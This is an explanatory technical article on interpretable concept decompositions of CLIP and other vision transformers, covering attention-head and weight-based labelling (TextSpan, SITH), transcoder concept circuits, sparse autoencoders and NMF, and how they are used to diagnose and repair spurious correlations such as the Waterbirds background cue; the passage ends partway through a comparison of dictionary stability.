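# Using interpretable concept decompositions to repair and adapt vision models

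## What concept decompositions are and which failures they are meant to fix

A concept decomposition expresses a vision model's representation of an image as a sum of parts, each standing for a property a person could name, such as a curved beak, a red wing or open water. Researchers use these decompositions both to understand vision models and to repair them. The usual example of a failure to repair is a classifier that sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds but labels a duck standing in a forest "landbird". Most of the forest birds in its training images were landbirds, so it treats trees as evidence of a landbird, and in this image that evidence outweighs the evidence from the duck itself.

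The example is artificial, but the fault is common. *CHOQOLATE* (2026), a paper on classifiers built from named concepts, cites the older husky example, in which a classifier relied on the snow in a picture rather than on the animal. It describes such links as widespread in CLIP, the focus of most work on concept-based repair. An accuracy score can reveal the mistake but not explain it. If the model's internal state could be separated into a "duck" part and a "forest" part, an engineer could look for the "forest" part, check that it causes the error, and remove it.

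### From patches to a single vector

CLIP's image encoder is usually a vision transformer (ViT), a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). A ViT cuts a picture into square patches. For example, a 224 × 224-pixel picture cut into 16 × 16-pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 of them. A learned linear map turns each patch's pixels into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the Base model and 1,024 in the Large one, and the model adds another learned vector that marks the patch's position. An extra vector, the class token, joins the 196 but corresponds to no place in the picture. It starts out the same for every image and gathers information layer by layer, and its final state represents the whole image.

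Each layer does two things to the class token. First, several attention heads work in parallel: each forms a weighted mixture of the patch vectors (and of the class token itself), passes the mixture through a matrix, and adds the result to the class token. Then a small feed-forward network transforms the class token and adds its result too. The patch vectors go through the same two steps. The important word is "adds". A layer never overwrites the vector it receives, an arrangement that engineers call a residual connection, and so the final class token equals its starting value plus everything that any layer added on the way. For a Large ViT, which has 24 layers, the image vector v is

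v = P (z₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a₂₄ + m₂₄)

where z₀ is the initial class token, a₁ is what the attention heads of layer 1 added to it, m₁ is what that layer's feed-forward network added, and P is a final linear map. Each attention term splits further, into the outputs of 16 heads, and each head's output into contributions from single patches. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, wrote the sum out in this way for CLIP, which makes it possible to ask how much one head, drawing on one corner of the picture, contributed to v.

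The equation is a slight simplification because it omits a normalisation step that recentres and rescales the class token before P. For any single picture, this step only shifts and multiplies by fixed amounts, which can be divided among the terms, but those amounts depend on all the terms together. A larger limitation is that the sum includes only direct contributions. What layer 5 adds also feeds into layers 6 to 24 and changes what they add, but the equation attributes these indirect effects to the later layers.

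### How CLIP chooses a class

CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million pictures with their captions from the internet. Within each batch, training raised the similarity between every picture and its own caption and lowered the similarity between the picture and all the other captions. The measure was cosine similarity:

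sim(v, t) = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

Here t is the text vector, v · t is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries), and ‖v‖ and ‖t‖ are the lengths of the vectors. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

A model that encodes images and text into the same vector space can classify images without any training on the task, which is called zero-shot classification. The procedure inserts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", encodes the sentences, and picks the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector. Radford and colleagues also rescale the similarities and convert them into probabilities, which does not change the chosen class.

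CLIP's choice between two labels can be split into contributions from individual parts of the model. Let w and l be the text vectors for "waterbird" and "landbird", each scaled to length 1. The length of the image vector v is the same in both cosine comparisons, so CLIP picks "waterbird" exactly when v · (w − l) is positive. Since v is a sum, this number is also a sum, with one term for every head and every feed-forward network. Suppose, for illustration, that the terms that respond to the bird add up to +0.03, those that respond to the background add up to −0.05, and the rest cancel. The total is −0.02, so CLIP labels the duck a landbird. Deleting the background terms raises the total to +0.03, which changes the label to "waterbird". Repair by deletion relies on this arithmetic, and the difficult part is knowing which terms respond to what.

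### Concepts and directions

The parts of the residual sum are not labelled, so nothing about the term a₂₂ shows that it concerns water. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026), a paper on reading out the visual representations inside language models that accept images, defines a concept as any interpretable, high-level property, such as wearing a hat or being yellow. For image models, a slightly narrower working definition is a visual property that a person can name and recognise, such as a colour, a part or a setting.

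Most methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents each concept as a direction in its vector space. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) states this for a vision model made up of an encoder, which turns an image into a vector, and a head, which turns the vector into a class. Concepts are directions in the encoder's output space, and one can compute how strongly each is present in a given image. CLIP is convenient because its text encoder can turn a phrase such as "a photo of a lake" into a candidate direction for that concept. But the hypothesis may fail for some properties. If "half hidden by reeds" has no direction of its own, a sum of directions will either miss it or spread it across related concepts.

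A concept decomposition rewrites a representation, or the weights that produce it, as a sum of parts that each belong to a concept. One approach starts from the model's own components and searches for words that describe them, as TextSpan, an algorithm by Gandelsman and colleagues, does for attention heads. A head's label can be misleading even when the sum it belongs to is correct. Another approach starts from a concept dictionary, which is a fixed list of directions, and rebuilds each representation from a few entries. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such a dictionary from data. A dictionary can leave a remainder that none of its entries explains, and the model may be using that remainder.

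### The Waterbirds test

A spurious correlation is a link that holds in the training data but isn't part of the definition of the class, such as the link between trees and landbirds. It harms a model's predictions only under distribution shift, when the images the model is used on differ from those it was trained on.

To study this under control, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs along their outlines and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl such as gulls, puffins and mallards counted as waterbirds, and every other species as a landbird. The water backgrounds were oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds were bamboo and broadleaf forests. Two bird types on two backgrounds make four groups. In the 4,795 training pictures bird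 and background nearly always agree, and only 56 pictures show a waterbird on land. In the test set each bird type appears equally often on both backgrounds, though landbirds still outnumber waterbirds. *ExMap* (2024) lists the sizes of the test groups:

| Group | Share of that bird type in training | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 95% | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 5% | 2,255 |
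| Waterbird on land | 5% | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 95% | 642 |

Average accuracy hides this fault, because a classifier that looked only at the background would be right on 95% of the training pictures. Sagawa and colleagues weight their average test accuracy by the training proportions, so a model that failed on every waterbird on land would lose little more than one percentage point. They therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four groups the model handles worst, which is zero for the background-only classifier. According to *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026), Waterbirds and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which hair colour correlates with gender, established worst-group accuracy as the standard measure of reliance on a spurious cue.

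Small gains on this measure can be due to chance, because an accuracy near 50% in a group of 642 pictures has a standard error of about two percentage points. Some labels are also wrong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) repeats an earlier finding that three of the species labeled as waterbirds are landbirds, so a model that classifies those birds correctly is scored as wrong.

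Zero-shot CLIP fits the Waterbirds set-up awkwardly because it never trains on the Waterbirds training images. If it confuses birds with backgrounds, it must have learned this from its 400 million web images, in which nobody controlled how often birds appeared with each background. A small classifier trained on CLIP's vectors with the Waterbirds training set can learn the 95% skew directly. Scores from the two methods are therefore not interchangeable, even when the encoder is the same.

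### Taking a part out

Ablation is the basic tool for testing a component, and often for repairing the model too. It replaces the component's output with a constant, so that the output no longer carries information about the image. Zero is the obvious constant, and the popular alternative is the component's average output over a reference set of images. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, points out that zero is arbitrary, since there is no reason to expect an output of zero to be neutral.

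A component's output on image x can be written as μ + δ(x), where μ is the average output and δ(x) is the variation from image to image. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, again for language models, that zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). After mean ablation, a head that responds to backgrounds adds the same vector for a lake as for a forest, and later computations still receive an input of roughly the usual size. After zero ablation, the head adds nothing, and accuracy may fall merely because μ is missing. Mean ablation also depends on the choice of reference images, because an average over forests is not a neutral background. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compared the two methods in convolutional networks, an older architecture that processes images with small sliding filters, and found that mean ablation did more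 damage than zero ablation.

### Three uses and the evidence they need

Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) claimed in their abstract that a scalable understanding of transformers is attainable and "can be used to repair and improve models". Researchers have since proposed three uses for concept decompositions. Diagnosis means finding the concept behind a failure, repair means removing or correcting that concept, and adaptation means adjusting the model to a new domain, using the concepts to guide what should change. Sometimes one decomposition serves several purposes. In *From Weights to Concepts*, for example, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) use theirs both to edit CLIP and to examine how further training changes the model.

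Plausible stories about concepts are easy to come up with, so the standard of evidence matters. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) object that interpretability researchers tend to compare their methods only with other interpretability methods. They ask for comparisons with ordinary tools such as prompting and fine-tuning, interventions that have the predicted effect without changing unrelated behaviour, and findings that hold across models and random seeds.

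Finding forests in the misclassified pictures does not show that forests caused the errors. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) found that CLIP errors previously attributed to background in an existing animal benchmark came largely from viewpoint, scale and confusion between similar species. Good evidence would be an intervention in which removing the suspected concept corrects the model's predictions on the failing pictures, while removing another concept that is equally active in them does not.

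For repair, the natural test is worst-group accuracy on images that were not used to choose the edit. That number can mislead on its own. In a two-class task, any change that makes the model favour "waterbird" will raise accuracy on waterbirds on land and lower it on landbirds, whatever the change removed. An evaluation therefore needs the scores of all four groups and a control. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) uses a sensible control, removing an equal number of randomly chosen active concepts. The repair should also beat methods that involve no concepts, such as retraining only the final layer on group-balanced data. A fair comparison has to consider the information each method needs as well as its accuracy, because balancing the groups requires knowing the background of every training image, as *CHOQOLATE* notes, and some concept methods do not need this.

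Adaptation matters because CLIP's zero-shot accuracy is uneven. Radford and colleagues found it weak on specialised tasks such as classifying satellite images, recognising traffic signs and detecting tumours in tissue. The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which trains the finished model further on data from the new task. Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe a version that replaces the output layer with one that has an output for each new class, then continues training on the smaller dataset. Fine-tuning needs no concepts, so a concept-based method has to perform better with the same labelled images, or equally well with fewer, without harming the model's existing abilities. The gain should also shrink when random directions replace the named ones; if it doesn't, it doesn't depend on the named concepts. A decomposition that only describes what fine-tuning changed may be accurate and interesting,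 but it doesn't show whether anyone could have used it to adapt the model better.

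## Decomposing a model by its attention heads and weights

The residual sum gives one term per layer, which is too coarse for repair, because a single attention layer may carry information about both the duck and the forest. A finer split is possible because each head's weighted mixture is itself a sum over tokens, meaning the image patches and the class token:

head output = Σᵢ αᵢ W zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the vector of token i as it enters the layer, and αᵢ is the attention weight that the class token gives it. The weights sum to 1 and change with the image. W, the head's value-output matrix, is the same for every image and determines what the head copies from a token. Multiplying by the final map P gives the contribution of token i through head h of layer l:

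c(i, l, h) = αᵢ P W zᵢ

ViT-L/14 splits a 224 × 224-pixel image into 256 patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which makes 257 tokens with the class token. Each of the 16 heads in each of the 24 layers contributes one vector per token, so an image has 24 × 16 × 257 = 98,688 vectors, all in the same 768-dimensional space as CLIP's text vectors. Summing over tokens gives one vector per head, and summing over layers and heads gives one vector per patch. The dot product of one of these sums with a text vector measures how far that head or patch moved the image's representation towards the text.

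Gandelsman and colleagues tested the patch vectors on 4,276 ImageNet photographs with annotated object outlines. They took the dot product of each patch vector with the vector for a sentence naming the object, and marked patches above a threshold as object. This classified 75.2% of pixels correctly, against 70.3% for GradCAM, the best of six other heatmap methods on that measure. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, point out that the tokens in such a sum belong to the component's input, not to the image. Earlier layers have already mixed information between positions, so zᵢ in a late layer no longer describes patch i alone. The segmentation scores suggest, however, that late tokens still mostly describe their own part of the image.

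### Which layers matter, and in what sense

To find the terms that matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced some of them with their averages over the ImageNet validation set and measured zero-shot accuracy on its 1,000 classes. They used OpenCLIP models, which are open reproductions of CLIP. Averaging out every feed-forward contribution at once cost between one and three percentage points:

| Model | Intact | All feed-forward contributions averaged out | Points lost |
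|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 3.18 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 1.13 |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 1.65 |

They then averaged out the attention layers, starting from the bottom. Accuracy barely changed until they reached the last four layers, where it dropped sharply. In ViT-L/14, those four layers contain 64 heads, few enough for a person to read through their labels.

This experiment changes only the final sum. Later layers still receive the real output of every feed-forward network, so the indirect effects are unchanged. The drop of 1.1 points therefore means that the feed-forward networks add little of use directly to the image vector, not that ViT-L/14 could do without them. The gap between direct and total effects should narrow towards the end of the network, where fewer layers remain to carry indirect effects, and this is one reason to concentrate on the late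 heads.

The concentration in late layers is not a general property of vision transformers. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested six image encoders by replacing the outputs of their layers with average values, starting from the last layer. CLIP and DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million images without labels or captions, fell to zero accuracy after losing their last few layers. Four models trained on ImageNet declined gradually and reached zero only after losing more than half their layers. The researchers suggest that ImageNet training stores useful features redundantly. If so, deleting a background signal from a few late heads could work in CLIP but fail in those four models, because other layers hold copies of the signal.

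### TextSpan: labelling a head with sentences

A head's vector lies in the text space, but the directions in that space are unlabeled. TextSpan, an algorithm by Gandelsman and colleagues, searches for sentences that explain the variance in a head's output across images. It focuses on variance because a head that added the same vector to every image could not help tell them apart.

1. Run a large set of images through the model and record the head's output for each. Encode a pool of candidate sentences with CLIP's text encoder, and keep only the part of each sentence vector that lies in the space spanned by the head's outputs.
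2. Take the dot product of each sentence with every recorded output, and choose the sentence whose dot products vary most across the images.
3. Subtract the chosen direction from all the recorded outputs and from all the sentence vectors.
4. Repeat the choice and the subtraction until there are m sentences.

The subtraction keeps near-duplicates out of the set. Once "Image with a red color" has been chosen, a sentence about pink is scored only on what it doesn't share with red. The procedure resembles principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance in the data, except that every direction has to come from a sentence. It is greedy, so it may not find the best possible set.

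ChatGPT produced the pool, starting with generic image descriptions. The researchers then asked it for more examples of patterns they had noticed in early results, such as colours and letters, and ended with 3,498 sentences. Such a pool favours the categories they already had in mind.

For many heads, the top sentences share a clear theme. Those for head 8 of layer 22 (the paper numbers layers from 0 to 23) all describe photographs of single letters, and those for head 1 of the same layer describe a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle, an oval, a rectangular object and a sphere. The sentences for head 11 of layer 21 mention Arizona, Alberta, Rio de Janeiro, Cyprus and Seoul. A person reads each list and writes the summary, which for this head is "geo-locations". Other lists have no clear theme. For example, the sentences for head 7 of layer 21 describe a pin, a thimble, a bookmark, a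 picture taken in Rwanda and a pen. The list alone doesn't show whether such a head has no single role, the pool lacks the right sentence, or the head makes sense only together with others.

To test completeness, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the output of each of the 64 late heads with its projection onto the chosen sentences, and replaced everything else with its average. With 60 sentences per head, ViT-L/14's accuracy fell only from 75.25% to 72.77%. This test is lenient because, according to Gentile and colleagues, each head's value-output matrix in this model has rank 64. The head's output can therefore vary in only about 64 dimensions, and 60 independent directions cover nearly all of them, whatever the sentences mean. The comparison with other pools is more informative. At every size from 10 to 60, the ChatGPT sentences preserved more accuracy than common English words or random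 vectors did.

### SITH: reading the weights instead of the outputs

TextSpan labels a head by its behaviour on a particular set of pictures, and a set without musical instruments cannot reveal a head that responds to them. SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), from Gentile and colleagues, avoids this by analysing the matrix W itself. Any matrix has a singular value decomposition, which rewrites its effect on a vector z as a sum of separate channels:

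W z = Σⱼ σⱼ (uⱼ · z) vⱼ

The dot product uⱼ · z measures how much of the direction uⱼ the token contains, so uⱼ is a reading direction. The head then adds the writing direction vⱼ to the class token, in proportion to that amount and to the singular value σⱼ. The uⱼ are orthogonal to each other, and so are the vⱼ. Each head has 64 channels, and the last four layers of ViT-L/14 contain 4,096 channels in total.

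TextSpan would describe a channel that writes "red" only as part of a head associated with colours, whereas SITH isolates the channel, so an engineer could set its σ to zero and leave the rest of the head unchanged. But σ measures only the channel's capacity. How much "red" reaches the class token also depends on whether the tokens contain the matching reading direction and whether the head attends to them, and the weights of W don't determine either.

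To name a writing direction, SITH passes it through the final normalisation and P into the text space. CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions of that space, so SITH also subtracts the average image vector from the direction and the average text vector from each concept. The image average comes from CC12M, a large collection of captioned web pictures. The paper's term "data-free" is therefore accurate for finding the directions but not quite for naming them, although one average is much easier to obtain than recordings of every head on a large image set.

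The simplest label would be the nearest concept, but a direction for "a red apple" would then come out as "red" or as "apple" if the vocabulary lacked the combination. SITH instead builds the direction as a weighted sum of a few concepts with no negative weights. A standard method for this, non-negative orthogonal matching pursuit, starts with the concept closest to the target. It then repeatedly adds the concept that best matches the residual r, meaning the part of the target still unexplained, and refits all the weights after each addition. Its choices can be hard to read together, because whatever reduces the error will do. COMP (Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit) changes the rule for choosing the next concept g:

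score(g) = r · g + λ × (average of g · s over the concepts s already chosen)

The reconstruction term, r · g, favours concepts that match the part of the direction not yet captured by the list. The coherence term favours concepts similar to those already in the list, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. With λ = 0.3 and five concepts, the strongest writing direction of head 8 in layer 23 decomposes into "pink red" (weight 0.31), "red telephone" (0.16), "red and white factors" (0.15), "scarlet reds" (0.15) and "red background" (0.14).

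TextSpan and SITH often agree on a head's theme, and SITH then picks out one member of it:

| Head | TextSpan, among its top sentences | SITH, for one writing direction |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 20, head 4 | Image with a pair of subjects; image with five subjects | two girls; doublepack; two combatants |
| Layer 21, head 11 | Photo captured in the Arizona desert; picture taken in Cyprus | ocean beach; surf culture; sandiego |
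| Layer 22, head 7 | Serene winter wonderland; crisp autumn leaves | late december; winterwear; barren trees in winter |

This agreement is somewhat reassuring because one method starts from outputs and the other from weights, though both rely on CLIP's text encoder for the words.

Some of SITH's labels are harder to interpret. In the colour head, one channel reads "orange" and writes "purple", and another reads "yellow" and writes "blue". Gentile and colleagues count such pairs as semantically aligned because both labels are colours, but this does not explain why a head should turn one colour into another. The sign of a singular vector is also arbitrary, because reversing uⱼ and vⱼ together leaves W unchanged. When a token has a negative component along the reading direction, the head writes the opposite of "pink red", so a list of concepts with positive weights describes only one side of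 each direction.

### Fidelity and coherence

| | TextSpan | SITH |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Head outputs on a large image set | Weights, plus an average image vector |
| What gets a label | A whole head | One direction within a head |
| Vocabulary | 3,498 sentences | ConceptNet 5.5, about 1.35 million concepts |
| Accuracy test | Replace the heads of four layers, average out the rest | Replace the directions of the last layer only |

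SITH loses almost no accuracy in its test on several image datasets, but the test is easier than TextSpan's because the other three late layers keep their original weights. A more direct measure of fidelity is the cosine similarity between a direction and its reconstruction. COMP scores between two simpler methods on this measure. Choosing the concepts nearest to the direction gives coherent lists but poor reconstructions, which hardly improve as the list grows. Plain matching pursuit gives good reconstructions, but it uses concepts that do not belong together. None of the methods reproduces every direction exactly, even with 50 concepts.

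Fidelity is also lower in layers 20 to 22 than in layer 23. Gentile and colleagues suggest that earlier layers hold simpler features, for which ConceptNet has few words, and that the final map P suits the last layer's vectors better than those of earlier layers. Either explanation would make labels less reliable further from the output. ConceptNet gave better reconstructions than three smaller vocabularies. This alone does not show that its words are right, because a larger vocabulary offers more near matches to any vector, meaningful or not.

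Gentile and colleagues asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to rate the coherence of each list of concepts from 1 to 5. "Vintage toaster" with "hiking" would earn a 1, and "cat" with "feline fur" a 5. This method can process thousands of lists and show whether a reader would find them easy to summarise, but not whether the summary is true of the vision model, because the language model is given only the words. The nearest-concept lists, for example, are highly coherent but miss much of the direction. COMP also has a built-in advantage over plain matching pursuit on this measure, because its coherence term directly rewards similarity between concepts.

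In a further test, the researchers retrieved the CC12M images closest to each direction and asked a language model that accepts images how well they matched the label. SITH scored consistently high across the last four layers and above TextSpan, even when TextSpan used the same ConceptNet vocabulary. This is better evidence, because a wrong label would now tend to lower the score. The test still covers only the images closest to each direction, and it does not show whether the direction affects any prediction. Establishing that requires an intervention, and both methods have been tested with one on Waterbirds.

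### Beyond value-output matrices: routing and concept circuits

A value-output matrix determines what a head copies, but not which patches it copies from. Another product of weight matrices, the query-key matrix, sets the attention weights, and it too has a singular value decomposition. Before normalisation, the attention score between a receiving token p and a source token q is

score(p, q) = Σⱼ σⱼ (uⱼ · z_p)(vⱼ · z_q)

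so each channel pairs something in the receiver with something in the source. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) applies this to DINOv2 and to a ViT trained on labels. It first splits every token vector into an overall average, the typical deviation at that position, and a remainder that depends on the particular image, called content. On 5,000 ImageNet pictures, simple classifiers could not recover a token's position from its content part above chance, so the split works as intended. Pairings of content with content accounted for most of the attention scores in both models, followed by pairings of content with position. The method needs no text encoder, but "content" is not yet a concept. The result describes what kind of information guides attention without naming the lakes or beaks involved.

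Feed-forward networks are the other omission, and the residual sum leaves out their indirect effects. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* models them with a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse network trained to imitate the feed-forward layers of an already trained ViT. For each layer, the transcoder turns the feed-forward network's input into a list of activations, most of them zero. It then reconstructs that layer's feed-forward output from the nonzero activations of this layer and all earlier ones. Each entry in the list is a candidate concept, which a person names by looking at the images that activate it most.

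Because an entry in layer 3 may write directly into the output of layer 7, the transcoder's weights contain links between concepts in different layers. Let s be an earlier concept and t a later one. The strength of their link is

w(s → t) = (sum of what s writes into the layers between them) · (what t reads)

A graph of such links is a concept circuit. Raw weights are misleading because two concepts can have a strong link but almost never occur in the same picture, so the method multiplies each weight by how often both concepts are active together. The paper calls the resulting circuit independent of the input. The circuit doesn't change from one test image to the next, but it still depends on data, because the transcoder learned its weights from ImageNet pictures and the multiplier is also calculated from data. The weights also belong to the transcoder, so the circuit describes the ViT only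 as accurately as the transcoder imitates it.

To test the circuits, the researchers picked 50 ImageNet classes at random, replaced the ten earlier concepts with the strongest links for each class by their averages, and measured accuracy:

| Model | Intact | Random concepts | Top ten by raw weight | Top ten by joint activity | Top ten by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
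| DINO | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| ViT trained on labels | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

DINO is the predecessor of DINOv2 and also learned without labels. In all three models, the combined score finds concepts that matter more than those found by either of its components alone. CLIP's accuracy fell sharply to 0.22, while removing random concepts raised it by six points. The effect was smaller in DINO, whose accuracy fell 14 points, against 3 for random concepts. Because the experiment removes whole concepts, it confirms that the chosen concepts matter but not that the links drawn between them are correct. According to the paper, its global graphs do not fully capture causal relations.

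A second kind of circuit describes a single prediction. To build it, researchers multiply the activity of an earlier concept by the gradient of a later one, which estimates how much the later concept would change without the earlier, and keep only the most influential links. For a photograph of a school bus, CLIP's circuit runs from "blue" and "grid" through "wheels" and "windows" to "working vehicle" and "school bus". To test these circuits, the researchers kept only the concepts in them, set all others to their average values, and measured how much of the class score remained. On CLIP, circuits from transcoders did better on this measure than circuits from sparse autoencoders of the same size, by 24.4% on average. Attention enters these circuits only indirectly, so transcoders complement the analysis of heads rather than replace it.

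### Vision transformers without a text encoder

Transcoders and query-key analysis work on any ViT, but people have to name what they find. TextSpan and SITH can name things automatically only because CLIP was trained to put images and text in one space. Models such as DINOv2 and DeiT (a ViT trained on ImageNet labels) have no text encoder to provide the names. The residual sum is also hard to write down for some designs, such as Swin and MaxViT, because they restrict attention to windows or blocks of the image, and Swin merges patches between layers.

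Balasubramanian and colleagues handle the two difficulties separately. Their method, RepDecompose, starts from the final vector and works backwards through the model's computational graph. It splits each linear operation into a sum and stops at the first non-linear one, so it doesn't need a new formula for each architecture. Like the CLIP decomposition, it returns only direct contributions.

CompAlign then translates the contributions into CLIP's space. It learns a separate linear map fᵢ for each component's contribution cᵢ, so that the translated parts add up to the vector v that CLIP gives the same picture. Training minimises

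1 − cos(Σᵢ fᵢ(cᵢ), v) + λ Σᵢ ‖fᵢᵀfᵢ − I‖

averaged over ImageNet pictures, without using their labels. The second part pushes each map towards a rotation, which preserves lengths. Without it, a map could shrink the direction in which a component mainly responds to shape and stretch a minor response to texture, and the component would end up with the wrong label.

DeiT's output layer contains one vector for each ImageNet class, which makes it possible to check the translation. Balasubramanian and colleagues ran TextSpan with those class vectors to get ten reference labels per component, then ran it again in CLIP's space after the translation. On average, 18.5% of the labels matched exactly, compared with 8% for a single map shared by all components and 15.5% for separate maps that were not encouraged to be rotations. Picking ten of the 1,000 classes at random would match about 1%, so the translation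 carries information. But even though some of the other labels are near misses, a label for a single DeiT component is much less reliable than one for a CLIP head. The translation is also fitted to match CLIP's vector, so any distinction present in DeiT but not in CLIP is likely to be lost.

Some CLIP heads have distinct roles, but the components of these ImageNet-trained models do not, and even perfect labels would not change that. Many components encode the same property, and in Swin and MaxViT, components respond strongly to a property only in groups. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore score every pairing of a component with a property, such as colour or location, instead of assigning each component one role. Removing background information from such a model requires ranking the components and choosing how many of the top-ranked ones to remove.

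## Decomposing a representation with a concept dictionary

When many components encode the same property, deleting one of them leaves the property in place. Their contributions all end up in the same final vector, however, where they may add up to a single direction. A concept dictionary works on that vector and ignores which component produced what. It is a list of directions d₁, d₂, …, d_c, and it approximates a representation v by a weighted sum:

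v ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_c d_c

Most of the weights z are zero, and each nonzero weight gives the strength of its concept in the image. The directions can be learned in training, but then a person has to work out what each one means. Alternatively, an engineer can choose the words first and get their directions from CLIP's text encoder.

### A worked example

This illustration uses invented numbers and only three dimensions. The vector v = (0.8, 0.5, 0.1) represents a duck in a forest, and the dictionary has four directions, each of length 1:

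| Concept | Direction | Dot product with v |
|---|---|---|
| duck | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 |
| forest | (0, 1, 0) | 0.50 |
| water | (0, 0, 1) | 0.10 |
| reeds | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.38 |

Keeping the two concepts with the largest dot products, and using those products as weights, gives

v̂ = 0.8 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1, 0) = (0.8, 0.5, 0)

The squared error is 0² + 0² + 0.1² = 0.01, about 1% of the squared length of v, which is 0.90.

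If the dictionary had no entry for "forest", the best remaining pair would be duck and reeds, which gives v̂ = (0.8, 0.228, 0.304) and a squared error of about 0.116, or 13%. The description would change from a duck in a forest to a duck among reeds, which suggests a bird at the water's edge, and the larger error would be the only sign that something is wrong.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an encoder, which turns v into a long list of activations, and a decoder, which turns the list back into a vector. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a Top-k version on language models:

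z = TopK(W_enc (v − b))

v̂ = W_dec z + b

Here b is a learned offset, and TopK keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Each row of W_enc detects one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction, so the columns of W_dec form the dictionary. Training adjusts both matrices and b to minimise ‖v − v̂‖² over a large collection of vectors, without concept labels. This encourages features to match concepts only indirectly. Each vector can use only k features, so the error is lowest when every feature captures something that recurs across many images.

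Older SAEs set negative activations to zero and add a penalty to the loss rather than fixing k. The penalty is λ times the sum of the activations. It also shrinks activations that should be large, and engineers can control sparsity only indirectly, by adjusting λ. The drawback of a fixed k is that an image of an empty sky gets as many features as one of a crowded street. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduces a method that keeps the n × k largest activations across a batch of n inputs, so some inputs use more than k features and others fewer. After training, a fixed threshold determines which activations to keep, instead of a comparison across the batch.

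Some features stop activating during training and stay dead because the reconstruction error no longer corrects them. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features were dead without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE, which had 16 million features, by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a second loss that trains dead features to predict the remaining error.

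An SAE usually has many more features than the representation has dimensions. A 768-dimensional space has room for at most 768 perpendicular directions, but a model trained on web images probably distinguishes far more concepts than that. The concepts' directions can overlap slightly with little interference, because each image contains only a few concepts and two overlapping ones rarely occur together. A dictionary of 768 perpendicular directions would have to merge concepts that the model represents separately. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) used five features per dimension by default, and *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) tried 8, 16 and 32.

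With the extra features, a decomposition is no longer unique. In the worked example, 0.8 duck + 0.5 forest + 0.1 water and 0.8 duck + 0.425 forest + 0.125 reeds both equal v exactly. Both also use three concepts, so neither is better on fidelity or sparsity.

### Non-negative matrix factorisation

An older way to learn a dictionary treats all the representations at once. Stack n of them as the rows of a matrix A, and look for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to it:

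A ≈ Z D, with every entry of Z and D at least zero

Each row of D is a concept direction, and each row of Z holds one image's weights on those concepts. No entry is negative, so each representation is a sum of parts that cannot cancel each other. Principal component analysis allows negative entries, so it can return a direction that means "more water and less forest". A typical algorithm starts from rough guesses for D and Z, then alternates between improving Z with D fixed and improving D with Z fixed.

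A row of A can represent a whole image or a single location within it. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) uses one row for each location in each image, which lets the factorisation pick out parts such as ears or tuning pegs that averaging over the image would blur.

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) needs non-negative data. Many convolutional networks produce such data, but a ViT's output contains both positive and negative values. Semi-NMF therefore requires only the weights to be non-negative, and Convex-NMF builds each direction as a weighted average of data points. Fel and colleagues show that clustering, principal component analysis, NMF and SAEs all minimise the same error, ‖A − ZD‖², under different constraints. SAEs are constrained to compute Z in one pass through a trained encoder, which makes them suitable for very large datasets.

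### Two training runs, two dictionaries

Fel and colleagues trained each method four times on the same data, changing only the random seed. To compare two dictionaries, they paired every feature in one with a feature in the other so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. A score of 1 means that the dictionaries are identical apart from the order of their entries. For DINOv2, with 2,000 concepts, they obtained these results:

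| Method | Variance explained | Stability between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| Older SAE with a penalty | 83.9% | 0.710 |
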